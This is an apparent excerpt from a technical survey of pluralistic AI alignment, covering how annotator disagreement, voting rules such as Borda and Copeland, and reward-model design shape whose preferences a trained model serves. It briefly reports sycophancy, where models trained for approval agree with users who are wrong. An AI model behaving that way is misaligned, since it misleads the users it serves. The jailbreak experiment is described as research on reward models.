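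Gabriel and Keeling propose a fair process for choosing principles. Suppose a citizens' assembly and a lone employee happen to write the same constitution, word for word, and a company trains identical models on the two copies. On this view, there seems to be a reason to call the first model aligned that doesn't apply to the second, although no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. Defenders of the simple thesis can easily reply that a company could choose the target fairly and then use any training method. But the example shows why good benchmark results wouldn't satisfy these critics.

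LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, thinks a fair process would leave much of the alignment problem unsolved. He uses the economic model of a principal delegating to an agent, and says that alignment can fail in three ways: the objective may be a poor proxy for the real goal, people may lack the information to check the system, or its principals may want different things. Agreeing on a procedure helps mainly with the third. He also argues that alignment is always relative to somebody, so complete alignment with everyone relevant is an incoherent idea for sufficiently complex systems.

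It isn't clear how much of this a defender of the simple thesis must deny. Christiano already defines intent alignment relative to an operator, and bad proxies and missing information cause problems for every target. LaCroix also concedes that aggregation can in principle preserve disagreement, and blames commercial pipelines for rewarding a single consistent product.

LaCroix's most distinctive prediction is that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was comparatively easy to align because it has a narrow goal and few direct stakeholders. The prediction is plausible, but LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, which would make the prediction hard to test on the systems that matter most.

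### A floor that no majority can lower

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, accept that humanity has no single set of values but think aggregating the values people have is dangerous. They want developers to train models for competence within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model must not break these constraints to gain approval, and it should refuse if it can't help without breaking one. Within these constraints, it can adapt to local conventions and to genuine trade-offs, such as between growth and conservation.

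Part of their evidence is that majorities and large minorities hold values that AI companies publicly reject. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe is never justifiable. They also think negotiated norms could have the same problem, because people who accept bribery may endorse it even in a fair negotiation. This is their main disagreement with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

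Kazeev and Phan expect the objection that their floor is a product of Western culture. They answer that each part can be checked against something other than public opinion: facts for accuracy, results for competence, a model's own probabilities for honesty, and the predictable application of rules for lawfulness. This answer works best for accuracy, because a flat-earth majority doesn't change the shape of the Earth, and a model trained to please that majority would be worse for everyone. Lawfulness is less independent of public opinion, because whether a model should help with a particular act depends on the law, which in a democracy comes from votes.

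The floor also resolves fewer questions than it first appears to. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a requirement of lawfulness wouldn't stop a model there from recommending it. Accuracy would require the model to report the evidence of harm, but what it should advise would still depend partly on values. In the city, all three positions on car-free streets are clearly above the floor, so the council would still need a way to choose between them. The proposal is a reasonable limit on aggregation, but it can't replace it.

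It also does not refute the simple thesis, since a floor is one more target, but it does cast doubt on the usual training data. Kazeev and Phan point to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained for approval to agree with users who are wrong, and want training to rely more on real outcomes. But sycophancy also affects models with one user, so this is a criticism of learning from approval in general.

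### Where the three views part

Few researchers hold every position in any one column below. For example, Conitzer and colleagues mostly want to adjust the pipeline, but they also consider building separate systems for groups that disagree strongly.

| Point in dispute | The same techniques serve any target | The pipeline needs adjusting | Groups need something different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is disagreement noise? | Yes, once the group has settled on a target | Partly, so developers should record who gave each label | Often not, because people have conflicting values and claims |
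| What do pooled rewards measure? | The group's score, if the labels follow a rule it accepts | The result of a voting rule nobody chose | Answers that may say little about welfare or rights |
| Can optimisation serve several groups? | Yes, by maximising one group score | Yes, with a rule or objective that protects smaller groups | Only within limits, because some claims should not be traded off |
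| Who writes the rules? | Whoever the principal authorises, before training | A representative group using a stated procedure | The people affected, through a process they can accept |
| Who judges the outputs? | Anyone who can apply the target reliably | A jury with an explicit rule for combining verdicts | People with a stake in the result, who can also contest it |
| Where are views combined? | Before training | In the labels, the rewards or the final answer, as the developer chooses | In institutions that keep working after deployment, or across separate systems |

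Experiments and proofs can settle many questions about noise, pooled rewards and optimisation. They can also show whether a jury judges more accurately than one person, or whether combining views later preserves more of a minority's opinion. But who has the right to write the rules is partly a question of legitimacy, and even a model that predicted everyone's views perfectly would not settle it.

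## Whether disagreement between annotators is noise or information

In the car-free streets example, nobody could tell from the anonymous comparisons whether 20% of the choices were mistakes or the views of a fifth of the city. Developers usually treat such choices as mistakes. They pay several annotators to label each item, take the majority's answer as correct and train on it. This works well when the annotators share a standard and some of them are careless. If five people each label an item correctly 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Adding more people brings that figure closer to 100%.

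The same arithmetic works against a minority whose standards differ. Suppose that 60% of a population finds a joke acceptable, 40% finds it offensive, and nobody makes mistakes. The majority of five random annotators will call it acceptable about 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. Adding annotators is the usual way to correct for carelessness, but here it makes the label more likely to leave out the view of the 40%. Majority voting can still be used on a divided group, but its guarantee of finding the right label assumes that there is one. Majority voting also changes the voting rule that a reward model trained on the labels applies.

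Some researchers drop the items that annotators disagree on. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) mentions work from 2009 that used disagreement to identify "hard" items and exclude them. This removes some badly written questions, but it also removes the questions that divide people from the model's training data.

Asking annotators to reconsider their labels is a better way to separate mistakes from real differences. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built this way, VariErr NLI. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their labels. They then reviewed all 1,933 explanations and judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. A label was probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, but if they stood by it and another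 annotator accepted the explanation, the pair probably has more than one reasonable reading.

### Keeping every label

Wu and Bodhwani describe perspectivist natural language processing (NLP) as rejecting the assumption that every subjective item has a single correct label. Its practitioners publish each annotator's label, often with some information about the annotator. They train models to predict how particular people would label an item, or how a group would split, and score those models against the actual spread of labels. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* calls training on aggregated labels "obviously inappropriate" for subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language.

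A developer who doubts that disagreement is information can still store each annotator's label and compute the majority from those labels. If only the majority is stored, the individual labels can't be recovered. Storing them also lets the developer check a model group by group, since a model can match the overall spread of answers and still be wrong about every group. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups correctly predicts a 50/50 split overall but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

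### Jury learning

Predicting that 40% of annotators would call a comment toxic doesn't settle whether to remove it. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to turn predictions about individuals into a decision. They used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The annotators also gave their gender, race, politics and other details. If any rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

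The method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict how each annotator would rate any comment. It works rather like a film recommendation system, combining the text with what it has learned about that annotator and the groups they belong to.
2. Choose the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The developer can vary this by topic, for instance by seating more women when a comment is about women.
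3. Draw 12 annotators who fit the description, predict each one's rating and take the average.
4. Repeat the draw many times and use the median jury's average as the verdict.

If J<sub>k</sub> is the k-th jury and â<sub>j</sub>(x) is the predicted rating of comment x by juror j, the verdict is

$$v(x) = \operatorname*{median}_{k}\; \frac{1}{12} \sum_{j \in J_k} \hat{a}_j(x)$$

The system also reports how often juries with the same make-up would have decided differently.

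The jury model predicted individual annotators' ratings much better than a standard classifier, which gives one answer per comment. On the five-point scale, its average error was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for the classifier. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual identities had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65. The classifier had been least accurate for this group, so the jury model came closer to predicting each group's judgments equally well.

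The user study is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that the choice of jury could matter in practice. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform and could analyse 16 of the results. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors found in the training data, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, which tended to be ones that annotators had disagreed about.

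This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. It also doesn't show that the jury's make-up caused every change, because the comparison replaced the classifier with a more accurate model at the same time. The method gives a lot of power to whoever picks the jurors. Gordon and colleagues point out that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier.

### How well models predict individuals

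The Learning With Disagreements shared task, a recurring competition, gives a more recent picture. For the 2025 edition, 15 teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets. They could predict how annotators would split on each item, how each particular annotator would label it, or both. These are the results for individual annotators, where zero is a perfect score and the baseline always guesses the most common label:

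| Task | Annotators | Baseline error | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, in nine languages | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm, on a six-point scale | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The error measures differ between tasks, so comparisons across rows mean little. The best systems did very well with four annotators who had labelled nearly every item and explained their answers. On irony, only the winning team clearly beat the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that irony was hard because there were so many annotators, but the sarcasm dataset had even more, and the best system cut the error there by about a third. The difference may be that an annotator's habit of rating everything high or low is easier to learn than their sense of irony.

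Opt-ICL, the system that came first overall, put as many of an annotator's past labels as possible into a language model's prompt. These examples produced large gains, while demographic details made almost no difference, though they did help some smaller models. The three leading systems predicted how annotators would split by predicting each person's label and adding up the results. These results fit the finding from jury learning that a person's past labels are more informative than their demographic group.

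However, every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether any of these methods would work for new people. Most of a chatbot's users are new in this sense, because they didn't annotate its training data.

### Why people disagree about chatbot responses

People could disagree about irony for different reasons than they disagree about which chatbot response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement about chatbot responses using the individual annotators' labels from two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each scored by three to five people, and its public version had left out the examples with the most disagreement. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24%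 of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference.

The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common was length, which contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, and prompts with several reasonable readings to 20% and 22%. For example, when one prompt asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one response described the server in the first person and the other imitated its command line. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to 14% and 24%. These figures are rough, because three of the researchers classified the same examples and agreed only moderately, but they would have to be very far off for carelessness to be the main explanation.

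Standard reward models mostly failed to detect these splits. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on aggregated scores from 1 to 5 rated its preferred response 1.57 points higher on average when annotators agreed, and still 1.34 points higher when they strongly preferred opposite responses. Bradley-Terry models trained on every annotator's label also failed. Given one pair of responses that divided annotators and one pair they agreed on, these models identified the divided pair 44% of the time on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing.

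The advice to keep every label needs a qualification. A single score per response can't distinguish two responses that everyone finds equally good from two that divide people, with some strongly preferring one and some the other, because both cases call for equal scores.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore gave each response a distribution of rewards, with a mean and a spread. Their model treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards as a tie and a difference of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. Suppose two responses have the same mean. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts that about 99% of annotators will call it a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call it a tie and about 45% will have a strong preference, split evenly between the two responses.

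This version identified the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which response people chose as well as a Bradley-Terry model did. Another version, which predicted the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. This is progress, but still far from reliable. A model can also detect that people are divided without identifying who is on which side, which is what personalised reward models try to learn.

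Evaluation has a similar problem. A language model acting as a judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. The researchers also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge. In 21 of them, some responses complied with the request and others refused, and the judge rated compliance above refusal every time. A model whose developer deliberately chose a cautious policy for contested requests would score lower as a result.

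### Varying the raters and the training

If disagreement contains information, discarding it should make the trained model worse. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The researchers then trained seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the data.

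They handled disagreement in five ways, with these average effects on toxicity, measured from 0 to 1:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a meaningful signal, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The table only partly supports this. Averaging also erases disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, just as two ratings of 3 do, yet it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating. The benefit may have come mostly from using more of the information about how toxic each response was. The amount of data also matters, as there were 5,475 toxicity ratings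 but only 1,761 responses, and requiring full agreement left even fewer examples.

The rating scale and the training method also affected toxicity. Training on five-point ratings reduced it by 0.242, against 0.198 when the researchers converted the ratings to yes or no. When they trained for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, direct preference optimisation cut toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled responses with one another, cut it by only 0.020.

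Who did the rating mattered less, though the effects were consistent. Men had about 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating, and models trained on women's ratings ended up 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. But people within each group also disagreed a lot, so a separate model for each group would still have averaged away many people's views.

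All these results depend on scores from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time in a check of 50 responses, but it applies one standard of toxicity to everybody. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of labels changes a model's behaviour, but not whether women and men, or liberals and conservatives, would have been equally happy with the results.

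### Giving people something to disagree about

Even a complete record of who chose what can miss differences between people if the options were too similar. If the city's residents compared two chatbot answers that both recommend closing more streets, their choices might show that some prefer bullet points, but not that a fifth of them want to keep driving.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that people within the same country vary widely in the values they prefer in responses to ordinary chatbot prompts. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, people chose between a default model response and three that the researchers had selected to express different values. The analysis used two scales from research on global values, one from traditional to secular values and the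 other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, whose English responses clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends and covered only 41% of people's preferences.

Preference datasets usually get their candidate responses by sampling independently from such models. Only 15% of four-candidate sets sampled this way contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised security. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

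They then tested whether training could steer models towards each of the four values. With independently sampled candidate responses, even from 21 different models, fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as expected by chance. The fine-tuned models won roughly 70–90% of the time when the candidates came from a single model and were deliberately varied. An AI judge both chose the preferred responses and scored the results, so the test measured what models could learn from the data, not whether real users were happier. It is still strong evidence that the usual way of collecting comparisons limits what models can learn from them, whatever training method or loss function is used later.

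It may also help explain why length and formatting came up so often in *Diverging Preferences*. If the candidate responses express much the same values, annotators are left to disagree mostly about style.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions split on a single prompt, which the InstructGPT data rarely allowed.

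### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Collecting many people's judgments on every prompt is expensive, so developers increasingly let AI models predict most of the labels. These predictions are better for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask which comparisons are worth sending to a human when the budget covers only some of them. In their method, the value of asking person i about a comparison is roughly proportional to

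$$s \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here s is the expected reduction in error from getting the person's real answer, estimated with the help of other AI models. The weight w<sub>i</sub> is higher for people the developer wants to prioritise. U<sub>i</sub> measures how accurately the current labels represent the person, with 1 being perfect. ρ sets how much to favour people the labels represent badly, with no such preference at ρ = 1. At ρ = −5, the same expected improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with a U<sub>i</sub> of 0.7 as for someone with a U<sub>i</sub> of 0.9.

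The method picks the most valuable comparison, updates U<sub>i</sub> and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible allocation according to the estimates, but they don't prove that the estimates are right. They also prove that spending a budget to maximise average accuracy can leave a group below an acceptable minimum, even when the same budget could have met every group's minimum.

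In the researchers' experiments, collecting real labels for 20% of comparisons gave a policy 75–86% of the average improvement it would have gained from real labels for every comparison. Choosing those comparisons at random, or by how uncertain the model was, worked less well. But the policy training used synthetic personas with synthetic preferences. They used real opinion surveys only to test how well the method improved the labels.

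Their results also suggest that fairer data doesn't automatically produce a fairer model. With ρ at 1, doubling the weight on a chosen tenth of the personas raised the accuracy of that group's labels by 9 to 10 percentage points and lowered it somewhat for everyone else. Yet when the researchers trained policies under four settings of the priorities, each measure of how well the policies predicted those personas' preferences varied by at most 0.13 points. A developer who gathers extra feedback from a neglected group should therefore test the trained model on that group.

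## What voting rule a reward model applies when people disagree

A standard reward model must give each response a single score, however carefully developers choose whose feedback to collect. When no set of scores fits all the annotators' comparisons, training finds the closest fit, which for a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another randomly chosen candidate response.

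Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to 1929, when Ernst Zermelo used it to score tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for RLHF.

### Why the ranking follows Borda scores

Suppose that there are m responses to a prompt, that annotators compare every pair equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. Training minimises

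$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which works out as

$$\sum_{z \neq y}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big] = 0$$

So the fitted model can be wrong about individual pairs, but it gets each response's average win rate exactly right. That average is the Borda score, B(y). Counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie adds ½ to both sides:

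$$(m-1)\,B(y) + \tfrac{1}{2} = \sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The sum now covers all m responses, so the right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response y. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward. The proof assumes that the best scores are finite. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee this by adding a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the ranking.

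Ranking responses by average win rate gives the same order as ranking them by value if the comparisons come from one person whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the two orders can differ if the comparisons come from a group.

### A case where the majority's favourite loses

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank response A first, B second and C third, and the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each response to each of the others, and the scores that a Bradley-Terry model learns when C's score is set to zero.

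| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

B wins, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Under the learned scores, B would beat A 58% of the time. Policy training then enlarges B's small lead. With λ at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives all three responses equally often, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time.

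The result depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which five people rank colours. Three of them rank blue first, but red wins by 7 points to 6 because everybody prefers red to green.

B isn't obviously the wrong answer, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, and mention the classic complaint that this rewards blandness.

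Which response is better for the group depends on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't record. Suppose a 60% majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the other 40% value B at 1, C at 0.1 and A at 0. B's average value is then 0.94 and A's is 0.60. If the majority instead values B at 0.1, the minority values C at 0.95 and A at 0.9, and the other values stay the same, B's average is 0.46 and A's is 0.96. Everyone's ranking is the same in both cases, so a reward model trained on the rankings would choose B in both.

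### Taking a majority vote first

Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments train on majority-voted labels. In the example, those labels would record that A beats B and C, and that B beats C.

The proof above still applies, but a response's average win rate is now the share of its rivals that it beats by a majority. That gives 1 for A, ½ for B and 0 for C, so A wins. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win.

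Taking the majority vote has changed whom the model serves. Training on every label gave 40% of annotators their first choice and everyone else their second, whereas training on majority labels gives 60% their first choice and everyone else their last. Both are respectable voting rules, but an engineer could switch between them without realising they had made a decision, because taking the majority vote may look like routine data cleaning.

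Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend taking the majority vote when several people label each comparison, a method they call Copeland RLHF. They show that it always ranks a Condorcet winner first, meaning a response that beats every other by a majority. The example shows that training on every label does not guarantee this, since A is the Condorcet winner there.

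### Whether one label per comparison is enough

Xiao and colleagues also explain why ordinary RLHF works so well in practice even though it can fail such basic tests. Developers usually collect only one label for each pair of responses. Every recorded preference is then 100% to 0%, as it would be after a majority vote, so training follows the Copeland rule. If one response wins all its recorded comparisons, it gets the highest score. They call this benefit "largely incidental", since it results from developers saving money on labels.

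The defence is correct about the labels, but it supports much weaker conclusions about the population. Suppose a different random annotator labels each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, because 40% of annotators prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and no response wins twice. So A comes first less often than B, even though A would win a majority vote against each of the others.

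For each prompt, an InstructGPT contractor ranked several responses. A single contractor's ranking can't contain a cycle, but its top response is that contractor's favourite rather than a majority's choice. Reward models also learn across prompts. If thousands of prompts raise much the same question, the labels from individual contractors may together approximate the original 60/40 split, and the reward model could again rank responses by Borda count.

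Xiao and colleagues doubt that picking a winner is the right goal for a model that answers the same question many times. They propose a target called group preference matching, which divides annotators into groups whose preferences Bradley-Terry scores can express, finds the mix of responses that suits each group, and averages the mixes in proportion to group size. In the example, the model would give A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. Converting the learned scores directly into probabilities gives about 38%, 51% and 11% instead. They prove that standard reward modelling can miss the target like this, and suggest reweighting the loss using the share of annotators who rank each response first. Reweighting would be a practical route to distributional pluralism, but it needs annotators' first choices among all the candidates, which isolated comparisons don't provide.

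### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between people as one case of a wider problem they call hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they received.

In one hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but could leave poorer students unaware of help paying for college.

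Pooling does less harm when the hidden differences are more evenly spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every response. This assumption is reasonable for careless mistakes but fits the Pell Grant example badly, because the differences between students are concentrated in one kind of answer. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, so a better loss function alone can't solve the problem.

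Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, at least tries to detect it. As in the later work by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y), and the chance that y beats z is

$$P(y \succ z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right)$$

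where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. Either version gives a value of r², the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. A low r² suggests that something important is missing from the model's inputs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on an Anthropic dataset. Annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half separately, and on both halves together without marking which comparisons came from which half. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

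| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
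| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method detected the missing information. The normal-distribution version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. Learning a distribution wasn't enough to prevent jailbreaks, because the new models scored harmful answers higher more often than the standard model did when responses were compared by average score. Resistance to jailbreaks improved with a more cautious score, which rates each response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution.

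The cautious score is in effect another voting rule, one that gives a near-veto to whoever likes a response least. That makes sense when the objection is that an answer would help someone commit a crime, but on the question of car-free streets, it could let a small group of residents block every clear answer.

The experiment is also an easier test than real disagreement. The hidden context was one of two sharply different instructions, each covering half the data, whereas groups of people overlap and vary in size. The formula treats the scores of two responses as independent, although the same person judged both. On ordinary disagreements about chatbot responses, the reward distributions of Zhang, Wang and colleagues were still far from reliable.

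### Near-duplicates change the result

A Borda score is an average over the candidates, so it depends on which candidates are included. In the 60/40 example, if three paraphrases of A are added to the original three responses, and annotators split evenly between any two versions of A, each version of A has a Borda score of 0.54 and B's score falls to 0.52. A then wins, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

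Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward models can have this problem even when the added response is only nearly identical to an existing one. They also produced it in a small experiment. They used GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original data scored descriptions about romance highest. After the researchers added near-duplicates, a new reward model scored descriptions about art highest.

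Their solution is to give less weight to responses that resemble others. Imagine the space of all possible responses, with similar ones close together. Each candidate's weight w(y) is the share of this space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;+\; \frac{c}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

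where c sets a small penalty on large scores.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a square that has candidates at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy is added beside one of the candidates with weight 0.375, the copy and the original have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two candidates drop to 0.34 and 0.24. Most of the copy's weight comes from the response it resembles. In the 60/40 example, B wins again if the four versions of A share a third of the weight and B and C have a third each.

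Procaccia and colleagues prove that small enough changes to a response have little effect under this method, provided that people's values also change smoothly between similar responses. In the Paris experiment, the reweighted model's scores hardly changed when the duplicates were added. But somebody still has to decide what counts as similar, because two answers that differ only by the word "not" could have very different meanings.

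The experiment doesn't show how often duplicates distort real reward models, as the paper acknowledges. Real responses may cluster, since Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that independently sampled chatbot responses mostly expressed similar values. The problem is largely specific to groups. If one person made all the choices, and those choices followed Bradley-Terry exactly, adding a paraphrase would not change the best-fitting scores of the existing responses.

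### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have its own score. Real reward models use one function to score all responses, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make a reward model score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

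They study linear reward models, which describe each response by a list of features and learn a fixed weight for each feature. Suppose the responses are answers about car-free streets and have two features: how strongly they support closing streets, and how clear they are. For 60% of annotators, an answer's value is its support plus its clarity. The other 40% want as little support for closures as possible and don't care about clarity. There are three answers:

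- a, with support of 2 and clarity of 1
- b, with support of 1 and clarity of 1
- c, with support of 0 and clarity of 0

The majority ranks three options a, b, c, and the minority ranks them in reverse. The best Bradley-Terry fit spaces the three scores evenly. Support also rises in even steps from c to a, so the model fits those scores with a weight of about 0.27 on support and zero on clarity.

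Each answer now gets a lightly edited version. The edits to a and b reduce support by 0.01, and the edited c has support of −0.01 and clarity of 0.02. Everyone prefers the edited c to the original, the majority because it is clearer and the minority because it supports closures less. But the new comparisons barely change the weights, so the reward model still scores answers almost entirely on support and ranks the edited c below the original. Ge and colleagues use a similar arrangement of six responses to prove that this failure can occur with Bradley-Terry and a wide range of other loss functions.

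Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* why disagreement matters. If all the annotators agreed, the model could get every comparison right and keep increasing its weights to become more confident. When they disagree, large weights lead to large penalties on the disputed comparisons, which keeps the weights small. The limited weight goes mostly to comparisons that are common or involve large differences, so a small edit has little influence even if everyone likes it.

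Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can reverse a unanimous preference. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers only the responses that a linear model could place in it without reversing any unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another algorithm for learning linear rewards, which violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model.

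Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can also fail to match unanimous judgments. Their result covers polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width of two or more. However, their counterexamples use more responses as the model gets larger, and the one for polynomials of degree 10 uses 112 carefully placed responses. The result is a good reason not to assume that reward models will match unanimous judgments, but it's weak evidence that large ones often get them wrong.

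Large groups rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more for constitutional training, where a few principles take the place of voters. A response could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. For linear models, they show that the problem disappears under suitable assumptions if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and involve differences of equal size. Even then, the model can fail to follow a consistent majority ranking. Developers may still be able to prevent some of these failures by choosing comparisons more carefully, without replacing the loss function.

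### Representing people or fitting one score

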